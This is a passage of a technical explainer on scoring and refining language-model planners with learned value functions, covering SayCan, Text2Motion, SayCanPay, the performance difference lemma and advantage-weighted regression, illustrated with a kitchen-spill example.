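# Scoring and refining language-model plans with learned value functions

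## What does it mean to treat a language-model planner as a policy?

A language-model planner is a large language model that writes the steps of a plan, such as "find a sponge" or a call to a search tool, for another system to carry out. Its training on text does not show which steps will work in a particular kitchen or on a particular website. Researchers can address this with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward. They treat the planner as a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible step in each state, and then train a value function, which estimates how well things will go from a state or after a step. Since 2022, they have used such estimates to guide robots in kitchens, and later agents that shop online or hold conversations.

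The grounding problem is how to tie a language model's proposals to what is possible and useful in the actual environment. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot that they have spilled a drink and asks for help. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives a reply that a language model might well produce, which is to try a vacuum cleaner. This is passable advice for a person, but the robot has no vacuum cleaner. The model's training text contained plenty about how people deal with spills, but nothing about what this robot can do or how the model's own suggestions would affect any floor.

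Restricting the planner to skills the robot has rules out the vacuum cleaner, but it solves only part of the problem. Ahn and colleagues point out that the right next step for "bring me an apple" changes if the robot already holds an apple. A list of skills doesn't include what the robot is holding.

The remedy assumes that the planner chooses the step and a controller carries it out. In the kitchen, the controller positions the gripper, opens and closes it, moves the base and determines when to stop. In a software agent, the controller may just be the program that executes a tool call.

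### States, steps and rewards

The standard model for choices of this kind is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. For a planner, each action is one high-level step. The reward is usually 0 until the end, when it is 1 for success or 0 for failure.

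The state is harder to define, because the robot's camera does not show the inside of the cupboard and the process is therefore only partially observable. *Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) takes the usual approach and defines the state as the history of the interaction so far, which turns the problem back into an ordinary decision process. Here, too, the state means the full history, including the latest observation.

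This works as long as the history includes whatever influenced the choices in the data. For example, a person steering the robot by remote control might see into the cupboard and open it only when the sponge was there. In the resulting logs, opening the cupboard would always go well, and nothing in the text would explain why. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how reinforcement learning assigns credit to a language model's actions, gives a small example in which such hidden information makes it impossible to tell from histories, steps and outcomes even whether a step helps or hurts. This particular problem doesn't arise if the planner produced the logs itself, working from the same history that the value function is given.

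One step may take the controller a few actions or several hundred. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, worked out the theory for this long before language models, under the name of options. An option has a policy for acting, a condition for stopping, and a set of states in which it can start. Their "open-the-door" option consists of reaching, grasping and turning the knob, stops when the door is open, and can start only where there is a door. (In these terms, the vacuum cleaner was an option outside its starting set.) Choosing among options gives a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions last for varying lengths of time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the equation for the value of a step a that lasts k controller actions and ends in state s′:

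Q(s,a) = E[ R + γᵏ V(s′) ]

where R is the discounted reward that arrives while the step runs, and V(s′) is the value of the state in which the planner gets to choose again.

The exponent k makes a slow step score badly even if it is the right one. With γ = 0.99 per controller action, a step of 50 actions multiplies the value of everything after it by about 0.61, compared with 0.95 for a step of five actions. Most work on language models avoids this problem. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1, which is harmless when every episode ends. Some evidence supports this choice. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-application tasks, and found that discounting shortened attempts but also made the agents fail more hard tasks.

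*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) explains that the usual convergence guarantees of reinforcement learning still hold when each step of a plan is treated as a single action, if the planner waits for one step to finish before choosing the next. A robot that stops mid-reach because somebody spoke to it doesn't meet this condition.

### Why the step is the unit to score

Although a language model outputs tokens and a robot moves motors, it makes more sense to score larger steps, such as turns, because each attempt contains far fewer of them. Zhang puts typical agent tasks at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-engineering set-up with about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt, or some 2,000 tokens per turn. If the only feedback is a single success or failure at the end, credit for that result must be divided among 64 choices when each turn counts as an action, and among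 131,000 when each token does.

Most of those tokens also have no effect on their own. The environment reacts to the completed step, which can be worded in many ways. Hong and colleagues score the strategy behind a conversational turn, such as an appeal to an organisation's credibility, rather than the sentence itself. They reason that the strategy keeps what matters for planning without the noise of phrasing. Motor commands pose a similar difficulty, since a small turn of the wrist helps or hinders dealing with the spill only through the step it belongs to.

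Ma and colleagues ran a fairly clean comparison between two of their training methods. Both gave any given attempt the same total score, based on final success and the share of the task's checks it passed, but only one also credited progress to the turn where it happened. On AppWorld's regular test set, that method completed 6.1, 3.4 and 2.2 percentage points more tasks than the other, for models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters respectively. Spreading the progress signal over tokens brought no improvement at any model size.

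Individual tokens matter again when training the planner, because training has to update every token. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) separates the question of how much credit an action deserves from how to divide that credit among its tokens. *VETTA* (2026) addresses both at once in a simulated household task. When the agent picks up a book, the whole turn gets an advantage of 2.348, and corrections then adjust single words, such as "take" by +0.180 and "from" by −0.695. The corrections average zero over the whole response, so the turn's advantage still sets the average. These token-level corrections don't matter when accepting or rejecting a whole step.

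Adding a higher level of planning does not automatically help either. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bad subgoals, or skills that do not reliably do what they are called on to do, can leave a system worse off than one with no hierarchy. When the levels fit together, the gains can be large. In *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one language model wrote a subgoal, decided at each turn whether to keep it, and chose the next action, with separate advantages for each kind of decision. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method solved 97.4% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, compared with 90.8% for the best earlier method. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, it solved 83.3%, compared with 75.0%. These results compare whole training methods, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the hierarchy.

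### Return, value and advantage

The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

V(s) is the expected return if the policy acts from state s onwards. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes step a in state s and the policy acts afterwards. The advantage is A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). All three depend on which policy is used.

In the kitchen example, suppose no sponge is in view. The numbers below are invented. The reward is 1 if the robot wipes the spill and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1, so every value is a probability of success. The unmodified planner, μ, chooses among three steps.

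| Step | Probability under μ | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the sponge" | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.11 |
| "find a sponge" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| "open the sink cupboard" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.39 |

The value of the state is the average of the Q column, weighted by how often the planner picks each step:

V = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.51

The action the planner ranks highest is the worst of the three. This is plausible, since written instructions for cleaning up tend to assume that the sponge is within reach. The action's Q is 0.4 rather than 0 because the planner chooses again after the gripper closes on nothing, and it sometimes recovers.

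The three advantages, weighted by μ, sum to zero. An advantage compares a step with this planner's usual behavior in this state, so it changes when that behavior changes. Suppose the planner instead opens the cupboard with probability 0.8 and takes each of the other steps with probability 0.1, then behaves as before. V rises to 0.82, and the advantage of "find a sponge" falls from 0.09 to −0.22, although nothing about the step or the kitchen has changed.

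Affordance is the probability that a skill will succeed if it starts now. It is narrower than Q, which covers the whole task. Reaching for an absent sponge has an affordance near 0 and a Q of 0.4. "Go to the table" might have an affordance near 1 but not help clean up the spill. Ahn and colleagues note that an affordance is itself a value function, for a reward of 1 when the skill completes and 0 otherwise.

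### What a critic is, and what it is not

A critic is a learned model that estimates V, Q or A, either as a number or in words. Several other things also score plans, and the literature does not use the names consistently.

A reward function scores what a step has already achieved, using a rule set by the designer. In one task that Ma and colleagues describe, a user wants a wake-up alarm moved earlier and all other alarms turned off. Their method reruns the task's acceptance checks after every tool call and rewards the change in the fraction that pass. Reading the list of alarms therefore earns nothing, and moving the alarm earns something, without any forecast of later steps. In the kitchen, a similar check on whether the floor is dry would give the same result before and after the robot opens the cupboard, so that step would earn no reward, while a good critic gives it 0.9. Developers sometimes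 learn the reward function too, for example from human preferences, so learning alone doesn't distinguish a critic from a reward function. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the two by time horizon, with a reward model predicting a step's immediate reward and a value model predicting its long-run contribution.

An outcome verifier evaluates an attempt only after it is finished. A learned verifier is harder to distinguish from a critic, or value function, because developers often train it to predict at every token whether the final answer will be correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the remaining difference to the training targets. An outcome model learns from fixed labels, while a value function usually learns from attempts by the current policy, so its targets change when the policy does.

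A process reward model scores intermediate steps. In mathematics the score normally means correctness, and a line of algebra is right or wrong regardless of who writes the next one. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this does not work for agents. A web agent can undo a poor click with the back button, and an agent that wants to post a comment may first have to leave the page to log in, which looks like moving away from the goal. The paper's model therefore predicts Q, as a critic does, with an extra training term for how much Q changes from one step to the next. In the kitchen example, "find a sponge" and "open the sink cupboard" are both sensible steps, so a test of correctness could not separate them, but their Q values differ by 0.3.

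The 0.6 that μ gives to "pick up the sponge" is the probability that the model writes those words, not its estimate of whether the plan will work. One can ask a model for that estimate directly, but the answers are poor. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the chance that a finished software patch they had written was correct. Over 100 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but only 22% of its patches worked. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

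The three models also ranked options poorly, which is a bigger problem than overconfidence because uniformly inflated scores still rank options correctly. Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure. The models' AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports slightly better results. Every model tested was overconfident, but most predicted their own success better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although Claude models did show such a trend.

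Training on real outcomes helps an agent predict whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter agent for matching its stated confidence to how recorded episodes had ended. Across three simulated environments, the AUROC of that confidence rose from between 0.46 and 0.58, which is close to chance, to between 0.68 and 0.85. The stated confidence had in effect become a critic, an estimate of V that shares its weights with the planner.

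The improvement is less useful for planning than it looks. A predictor given only the step number and the length of the output scored between 0.79 and 0.86 on the same recordings. In live training, Hathidara found that the agent learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but had much more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Predicting failure is enough for deciding when to call a human. But choosing between the cupboard and the missing sponge requires comparing steps within one state, and a score that only tracks how hard the task is will be the same for all three steps.

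A usable score can be applied in three ways. The system can use it to choose among the planner's proposals. Q and the advantage give the same ranking here, because V is the same for every step in a state, so the robot opens the cupboard with either one. The system can also ask for a revision when a proposal scores too low, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) do in *Towards Efficient LLM Grounding for Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration*, with a planner they describe as "a special RL policy". The advantage is convenient for this because it has a natural zero, and "pick up the sponge", at −0.11, falls below it. Finally, the developer can train the planner on the scores, so that the 0.1 probability it gives to opening the cupboard rises and the critic has less to correct the next time someone spills a drink.

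## How can a robot's own success estimates choose the next step of a plan?

One simple way to choose the next step is to multiply the robot's estimated chance of success at each step by the planner's probability for that step, then carry out the step with the highest product. Ahn and colleagues did this in 2022 with SayCan, a system for a mobile robot in an office kitchen. A language model rated how well each skill suited the instruction ("say"), and a second set of estimates gave the robot's chance of completing it ("can"). The rule follows from two assumptions, which led to many of its later difficulties.

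### Why multiply the two numbers?

SayCan has a fixed library of skills. Each comes with a controller, a short description such as "pick up the sponge", and an affordance. For every skill, the robot needs the probability that using it now makes progress on the instruction. This splits according to whether the skill works:

P(progress) = P(success) × P(progress | success) + P(failure) × P(progress | failure)

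Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, so the second term vanishes. They also assume that a successful skill makes progress with probability p(a | instruction), which is the probability the language model gives to the skill's description as the next line of the plan. What remains is:

P(progress) ∝ p(a | instruction) × P(success | s,a)

The last factor is the affordance, which reinforcement learning can supply as a value function. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discount. If the controller succeeds with probability p, its expected return is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. A discount would lower the value of a slow but reliable skill, making it look like a risky one.

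A value function also estimates how well one particular controller will do. For picking things up, SayCan took its value function from a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but moved the arm with one trained to imitate human demonstrations, because imitation gave higher success rates. The affordance therefore estimated the success of the reinforcement-learning controller, which if anything understated the robot's chances.

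The language model's score is the less reliable factor in the product. Ahn and colleagues warn that misspellings, or "a" where "an" belongs, can distort the scores, and that a prompt whose examples are all about apples distorts the scores for apples, though none of this affects whether fetching an apple is useful. The assumption about failure is also too simple, because it assigns a failed grasp no value whether the robot can try again or has knocked the glass off the counter.

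### The selection loop

At each step, SayCan scores every skill in its library. It gives the language model a prompt with 17 worked examples, the instruction and the steps so far, then reads off the probability of each skill description as the next line. It also estimates each skill's chance of success, or affordance, from the robot's current state, including its camera image. SayCan multiplies the two numbers for each skill, runs the skill with the highest product, adds its description to the plan and repeats the process until "done" has the highest product. In response to a spill, the robot found a sponge, picked it up, brought it to the person and stopped.

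Only the affordances carry information about the room. The language model receives the instruction and the list of steps already taken, so its probabilities are the same whether the sponge is on the counter or missing. If a skill fails, its description stays in the plan, and the language model scores the next step as if the skill had succeeded. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot easily react when a skill fails despite having a high value.

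In the kitchen example from the previous section, with invented affordances, the rule gives the following products:

| Step | Language-model probability | Affordance | Product | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the sponge" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.4 |
| "find a sponge" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| "open the sink cupboard" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The affordance helps here by ruling out the step the language model scores highest, which is also the worst one, so the robot looks for a sponge instead. But the cupboard has the highest Q, and its product is only a third of the sponge's. Even if success were certain, the cupboard's product would be only 0.1, which is still too low to win. The robot can do either of the last two steps equally well, so the language model's score decides between them. The two steps differ in what happens afterwards, which an affordance doesn't measure.

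Replacing the affordance with Q wouldn't be enough either. The products would be 0.24, 0.18 and 0.09, and the robot would reach for the missing sponge. Even a perfect estimate of long-run value can't correct the choice if the language model gives the wrong step a high enough probability.

### What the kitchen experiments found

Ahn and colleagues tested the robot on 101 instructions involving 15 objects and five locations, both in the mock kitchen where it had learned its skills and in a real office kitchen. Three people judged each plan and each execution, and two had to agree for it to count as successful. In the mock kitchen, 84% of plans were correct and 74% of executions succeeded. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. The move hardly affected planning, but the skills became less reliable.

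Without the affordances, when the robot took the language model's top-ranked skill, 67% of plans were correct. A second baseline let the language model write its plan freely and matched each line to the most similar skill, which gave 74%. Adding the affordances improved on the first baseline by 17 points and the second by 10. The paper's introduction describes this as nearly doubling performance, but in these figures only the share of wrong plans changed by about a factor of two, falling from 33% to 16%.

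Affordances helped much more with some instructions than with others. Eleven instructions depended on the robot's state, such as putting a can on the far counter when the robot might already be holding it. SayCan planned seven of these correctly (64%), compared with two (18%) without affordances. On the 15 longest tasks, it planned 11 correctly (73%), compared with 10 (67%) without affordances. The numbers are small, but this is roughly what one would expect from an estimate that covers only the current skill.

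Most failures on long tasks came from the language model choosing "done" too early, for example after the robot had brought only one of two objects. Overall, 65% of errors came from the language model and 35% from the affordances. This split depends on the language model used, which was PaLM (540 billion parameters). When Ahn and colleagues replaced it with FLAN (137 billion parameters), correct plans fell to 70%. Planners have improved so much since 2022 that the ratio is probably a poor guide to current systems.

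### Putting different skills on one scale

The product only makes sense if an affordance of 0.5 means the same thing for every skill. Otherwise, the robot will favour whichever kind of skill happens to produce large numbers. Ahn and colleagues report that their raw values needed calibration before they could serve as probabilities, and that they chose the settings empirically. The appendix gives these affordances:

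| Skill | Affordance |
|---|---|
| Pick up an object | Learned value, rescaled so that 0.2 or less becomes 0 and 0.5 or more becomes 1 |
| Go to a place or find an object | Set by distance, with a range of 0 to 100 metres |
| Put down an object | Always 1 |
| Use a drawer | A hand-written rule that all drawer skills are possible if the robot is next to the drawer |
| Stop ("done") | Always 0.1 |

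The constants strongly affect the result. A raw value of 0.5 for picking up an apple becomes an affordance of 1. If the top of the range were 1 instead of 0.5, the same value would become 0.375, and the skill's product would fall by almost two-thirds. The formula for distance appears to contain a misprint, because its numerator and denominator are identical, so it always equals 1. If the intended affordance falls from 1 to 0 over 100 metres, it would still be close to 1 anywhere in a kitchen.

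In practice, therefore, only the picking skill had a learned value function. SayCan also had a rule against repeating a completed skill, such as driving to a table the robot was already beside. The version without affordances chose skills by language-model score alone, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from learning and how much from hand-written rules. The experiments also didn't test a case like the hidden sponge, because "find a sponge" meant driving to a location the system already had.

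Ahn and colleagues later added drawer skills, whose affordances weren't really success probabilities. The hand-written rule treated these skills as possible whenever the robot stood in the right place. Across 21 requests, every plan was correct, but only 33% of executions succeeded. The robot often failed to open the drawer wide enough or to close it fully.

### Scoring a whole sequence

Better calibration doesn't help when a step succeeds in a way that makes a later one fail. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that must put an out-of-reach box on a rack. It has to pick up a hook, pull the box closer, pick up the box and place it. Many grips would count as successfully picking up the hook, but only some let the robot pull with it. Scoring one skill at a time doesn't favor those grips.

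Text2Motion instead estimates the probability that every skill in the sequence succeeds:

P(all succeed) ≈ Q₁(s₁,a₁) × Q₂(s₂,a₂) × … × Q_H(s_H,a_H)

Each a holds the details of a skill, such as where to grip or how far to pull. A learned model predicts the state after each skill, and an optimiser adjusts all the details together. The notation is a little misleading, because each Q covers only one skill and is really an affordance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gripping the hook near its tip has a 0.95 chance of success but then leaves only a 0.2 chance of pulling the box, while gripping its handle has a 0.85 chance of success and leaves a 0.8 chance of pulling the box. A robot that looks one step ahead chooses the tip, but Text2Motion chooses the handle because it multiplies the two probabilities, which gives 0.19 for the tip and 0.68 for the handle.

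The language model first turns the instruction into a goal condition that the system can check, such as two boxes being on the rack. The system then prompts the language model for several complete plans and checks each one. If none works, it adds a single skill, chosen by multiplying the language model's probability by the affordance in the predicted state, and prompts for complete plans again from there. The robot starts moving only once the system has a plan whose predicted states meet the goal condition.

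Lin and colleagues tested this on six table-top tasks, with ten random arrangements of each. Text2Motion succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 13% for earlier language-based planners. Those planners were versions of SayCan and its successor, Inner Monologue, which also gives the language model the result of each step. Their success rates never exceeded 20%, even though they could retry failed skills and completed between 50% and 80% of the subgoals.

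The gap between subgoals reached and tasks finished is good evidence that a plan can fail even when each step is feasible. The sixfold advantage of planning over sequences may not hold in general, because Lin and colleagues chose tasks with these dependencies between steps. They also found that planners that added one skill at a time got stuck repeating feasible skills, because the language model favoured the most recent text in its input. Affordance scores don't prevent this if the repeated skill keeps working.

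Looking ahead requires more reliable estimates. Lin and colleagues note that a Q-function can give a spuriously high value in situations unlike its training data, such as putting down a dish that the robot isn't holding. They therefore train several Q-functions for each skill and reject a step when the values differ too much. Without this check, choosing the highest score tends to select steps whose values are too high. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) revisits Text2Motion and adds that planning needs more accurate Q-functions than learning a controller usually does. Besides finding the best available motion, as a controller does, a planner has to predict when even that motion will fail.

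Text2Motion would not necessarily open the cupboard either. It assumes that a perception system has already located every relevant object, which is not true when the sponge is hidden. The product also counts any failed skill as a failure of the whole plan, so it leaves out the chance of recovering.

### Adding an estimate of payoff

A sequence can also be feasible and wasteful. Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023), in *SayCanPay*, give an example from a simulated grid of rooms, where an agent can pick up a red key or a green ball. Both are equally feasible, but the ball is more useful for the goal. They therefore multiply three numbers:

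score = Say × Can × Pay

Pay is a small model that estimates how close a step brings the agent to the goal. Hazra and colleagues train it on plans from an expert planner. The training target is 1 for the last step of a plan, δ for the step before it, δ² for the one before that, and so on, where δ is between 0 and 1. Steps taken from unrelated plans have a target of 0. Pay is in effect a discounted value function for the expert. Discounting would distort a success probability, but it is useful here because the method is meant to rank shorter plans higher.

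The method mostly made plans shorter rather than more successful. Hazra and colleagues compared scores with and without Pay for two language models on four sets of tasks. In the version that kept three partial plans at a time, adding Pay changed the number of successful plans out of 100 by between −6 and +9, with no change in three of the eight comparisons. Pay was meant to increase the number of successful plans that were also as short as the expert's, and this number rose modestly in seven of the eight comparisons, by up to 14.

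The scores can only be trusted so far, because neither Can nor Pay was trained on failed attempts. The Can model's examples of infeasible steps were steps that the expert took at another time or in another task, and some of these may well have been feasible. This is a weakness if, as noted for Text2Motion, planning estimates must describe failure as well as success.

The learned scores sharply reduced success on unfamiliar tasks. In one set, the planner had to put blocks in bowls, with colours and numbers of blocks that the scoring models had not seen. The language model Flan-T5, choosing one step at a time without any learned score, solved 94 of 100 tasks. Adding the Can score reduced this to 26, and adding Pay as well reduced it to 18, because the learned scores overruled choices that were mostly right.

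Scoring also can't select a step that was never suggested. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the full method solved 50 of 100 tasks with the language model Vicuna. When Hazra and colleagues replaced Vicuna with a source that always included the correct step among its suggestions, the method solved 92.

Adding payoff would not necessarily send the robot to the cupboard. If Pay equaled Q, the three scores would be 0.024, 0.162 and 0.081. "Find a sponge" would still score highest, but by a factor of two instead of three. The product also counts feasibility twice, since Q already includes the chance that the step fails.

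### What current robot planners use instead

The skill library has lasted better than the separate affordance scores. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) still presents SayCan as an example of choosing among predefined skills, and notes that a task requiring a missing skill still cannot be done. *Pixel* (Tao, Liu et al., 2026) describes a wheeled humanoid robot whose planner, Gemini 3.5 Flash, also chooses from a fixed library. Each entry contains a description, an instruction for the controller and a visual test of success, but no learned estimate of the chance that the skill will work. The planner uses the camera image to propose a sequence of skills for the user to approve, then checks whether each skill passes its test. If progress repeatedly stalls, the robot stops and asks for help.

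Part of the reason is presumably that these planners take images as input. SayCan's language model couldn't detect whether a sponge was on the counter, so another component had to supply that information. Separate value functions also took a lot of computing to train. SayCan's needed about 100 hours on 16 specialised chips, with 3,000 processors collecting simulated attempts and another 3,000 computing training targets. A model that takes images as input can judge the obvious cases without a separately trained value function, but it may still be bad at predicting whether a particular gripper will hold a particular cup.

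Much of the work has therefore moved from predicting whether a skill will succeed to checking whether it did. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) describes a planner that calls skills as tools and then examines the result. In one example, a grasping skill reports success, but the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf, so the planner looks from another side and tries a different grasp. Some recent systems let the planner send movement targets to the robot without a skill library.

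Checking progress is also hard. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a Google planning model that follows a task on video and decides when to move on. It placed video frames in the correct fifth of a task 57.4% of the time, more often than the competing models they tested, but it was 91.3% accurate at finding the moment when a key event happened.

Recent planners still use predictions of success. *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (2026) trains one model to recognise objects, plan steps and predict whether an action will succeed in the current situation, so a single network does what SayCan divided among many estimates. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), in its review of the field, describes other planners that reconsider a skill after predicting the states it might lead to. A learned value doesn't automatically improve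 that kind of search. In *V-VLAPS*, Ren, Salamatian and colleagues (2026) added one to a search over robot actions, and overall it performed only as well as the same search without it.

Checking afterwards works well when a failed attempt does little harm, as when the robot misses a cup and it stays on the shelf. It is less useful if the cup falls and breaks, so it still helps to estimate an affordance beforehand. Like an affordance, a check on a single skill doesn't account for later steps in the plan. It can confirm that the robot opened the cupboard, but not that opening the cupboard was a better choice than looking for a sponge.

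## Why should preferring high-advantage steps improve a planner?

Unlike an affordance, the advantage covers the rest of the task, but it assumes that the unmodified planner, μ, chooses every step after the one being scored. If the advantages are correct, the separate gains of a planner that follows a critic's scores add up exactly to produce a better plan, even though that planner repeatedly departs from μ.

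### The performance difference lemma

The result comes from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π from the start of a task. For any two policies π and μ:

J(π) − J(μ) = E_π[ A_μ(s₀,a₀) + γA_μ(s₁,a₁) + γ²A_μ(s₂,a₂) + … ]

A_μ is the advantage relative to μ, and E_π is an average over attempts in which π chooses the steps. The new planner's gain is therefore the average sum of μ's discounted advantages along the paths π takes.

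The proof takes a few lines. The advantage of a step is, on average, its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present one:

A_μ(s_t,a_t) = E[ r_{t+1} + γV_μ(s_{t+1}) − V_μ(s_t) ]

If we multiply this by γᵗ and add up all the steps, the value of every state after the first appears twice, with the same discount and opposite signs, and cancels. This leaves the discounted rewards minus V_μ(s₀). Over π's attempts, the discounted rewards average J(π) and V_μ(s₀) averages J(μ).

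In the kitchen, μ wipes up the spill with probability 0.51. Suppose a new planner opens the sink cupboard, which has an advantage of 0.39, and then takes a step with an advantage of 0.05 (a number invented for this example). It leaves the remaining steps to μ, whose advantages average zero. The new planner succeeds with probability 0.51 + 0.39 + 0.05 = 0.95.

If every term in the sum is at least zero, so is the total. A planner that always takes steps of non-negative true advantage therefore can't do worse than μ on average. Such a step always exists because the advantages in a state average zero under μ, so they can't all be negative. Improvement can stop when no step in any state has a positive advantage, because the lemma then implies that no planner can beat μ.

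Even this condition is stricter than necessary. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) apply the lemma to agents that choose among several proposed commands at each turn. They point out that the advantage only has to be non-negative on average over the states the new planner visits, so good choices can make up for some bad ones.

Averaging over those states is difficult in practice because the available data usually come from μ. Suppose μ gets the cupboard open in 10% of attempts. The new planner opens it every time, a step with an advantage of 0.39, but then takes a step with a Q of 0.4 in a state with a value of 0.9, for an advantage of −0.5. Averaged over the states that μ visits, the estimated gain is 0.39 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.34. But the new planner always reaches the open cupboard, so the true change is 0.39 − 0.5 = −0.11.

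Kakade and Langford's remedy is to use the new policy only part of the time. If its average advantage 𝔸 on μ's states is positive, mixing a small enough share of it into μ is certain to improve on μ. With returns scaled to run from 0 to the maximum reward R, they show that a share of (1 − γ)𝔸/4R guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/8R. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the planner would follow the new policy on one step in 400, for a guaranteed gain of 0.00125. A change this small is not much use, but later methods have kept the idea of limiting how far a policy moves from μ.

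### The best policy that stays close to μ

In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) look for the policy π with the highest average advantage on μ's states, subject to a limit on its distance from μ. The limit keeps π's states similar to μ's, so the average advantage is still a reasonable guide to the true gain. They measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical policies and grows as π gives more probability to steps that μ rarely takes.

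It is easier to work with a price than a limit. Let β be the price of one unit of divergence. In each state, the best π maximises:

Σ π(a|s) A(s,a) − β Σ π(a|s) log[ π(a|s) / μ(a|s) ]

where both sums run over the possible steps. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one step to another can't help, so A(s,a) − β log[π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] must be the same for every step. Solving for π gives:

π(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp( A(s,a)/β ) / Z(s)

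Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The new policy is thus proportional to the old one times exp(A/β).

β is in the same units as the return. If one step's advantage exceeds another's by β, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of about 2.7. A large β leaves the planner almost unchanged, while a small one puts nearly all the probability on the step with the highest advantage.

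For the sponge example with β = 0.2, the factors exp(A/β) are 0.58, 1.57 and 7.03. Multiplying them by μ gives 0.35, 0.47 and 0.70, and dividing these by their sum, 1.52, gives the probabilities below. The last row shows a simpler rule that keeps only the steps with positive advantage.

| Policy | "pick up the sponge" | "find a sponge" | "open the sink cupboard" | Expected Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
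| μ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| β = 1 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Positive-advantage filter | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.675 |

Expected Q is the probability of success if the new policy chooses this one step and μ chooses the rest. A planner that reweights every step does at least as well, because the weighting moves probability towards steps with higher advantages in each state. The average advantage is zero under μ, so this shift can't make it negative.

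The formula resembles SayCan's product of a language-model probability and a score, but it adds a parameter, β, that controls how much the score can change the language model's ranking of steps. When β is below about 0.27, the cupboard step becomes the most likely.

### Advantage-weighted regression

Using the formula directly requires μ's probabilities and a score for every possible step. Peng and colleagues instead train a new policy to imitate recorded steps, weighting each by exp(A/β). The frequency of each recorded step already reflects μ's probabilities, so the weights supply the rest of the formula.

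Peng and colleagues' method, advantage-weighted regression, repeats three operations. It runs the current policy and stores the attempts, fits a value function V to the stored returns, and then trains the policy on the stored steps, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage, which is the observed return minus V. The policy learns only from steps that were actually taken, so it doesn't rely on scores for unfamiliar actions. Peng and colleagues attribute the method's good performance on fixed datasets to this use of only observed steps.

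The weights can become very large. With β = 0.05, opening the cupboard would have a weight of about 2,400, compared with 6 for finding a sponge, so one lucky recording could dominate training. Peng and colleagues cap the weights for this reason.

Success-or-failure rewards also distort the weights, because the return of one attempt is 0 or 1 even if the step's Q is 0.6. With β = 0.2, every successful attempt from our kitchen state gets a weight of 11.6 and every failure gets 0.08. Averaging those weights over many attempts gives the three steps probabilities of about 0.47, 0.35 and 0.18, and an expected Q of only 0.56 instead of 0.69. The results differ because the formula uses the exponential of a step's average return, which is not the same as the average of the exponentials from single attempts. Peng and colleagues reduce the noise in single returns by replacing part of each one with a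 value estimate. A critic that estimates Q directly would also help.

In simulated control tasks, the method beat reward-weighted regression, an older method that uses exp(return/β) without subtracting V, on all six standard benchmarks. On a running task, it scored 9,136 and reward-weighted regression scored 1,400. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid, it scored 4,996, well below the 8,048 scored by soft actor-critic, a leading method. When trained only on recordings of another policy, it matched or beat that policy.

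Removing V from the weights noticeably hurt performance. Without V, recordings from easy states get larger weights than those from hard ones, so training concentrates on the easy states. This is slightly surprising, since V is the same for every step in a state and cancels in the formula, but it doesn't cancel in training. The experiments used small networks on motor-control tasks, so they show that the weighting can work, but not how much it would help a language-model planner.

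### Keeping only the steps with positive advantage

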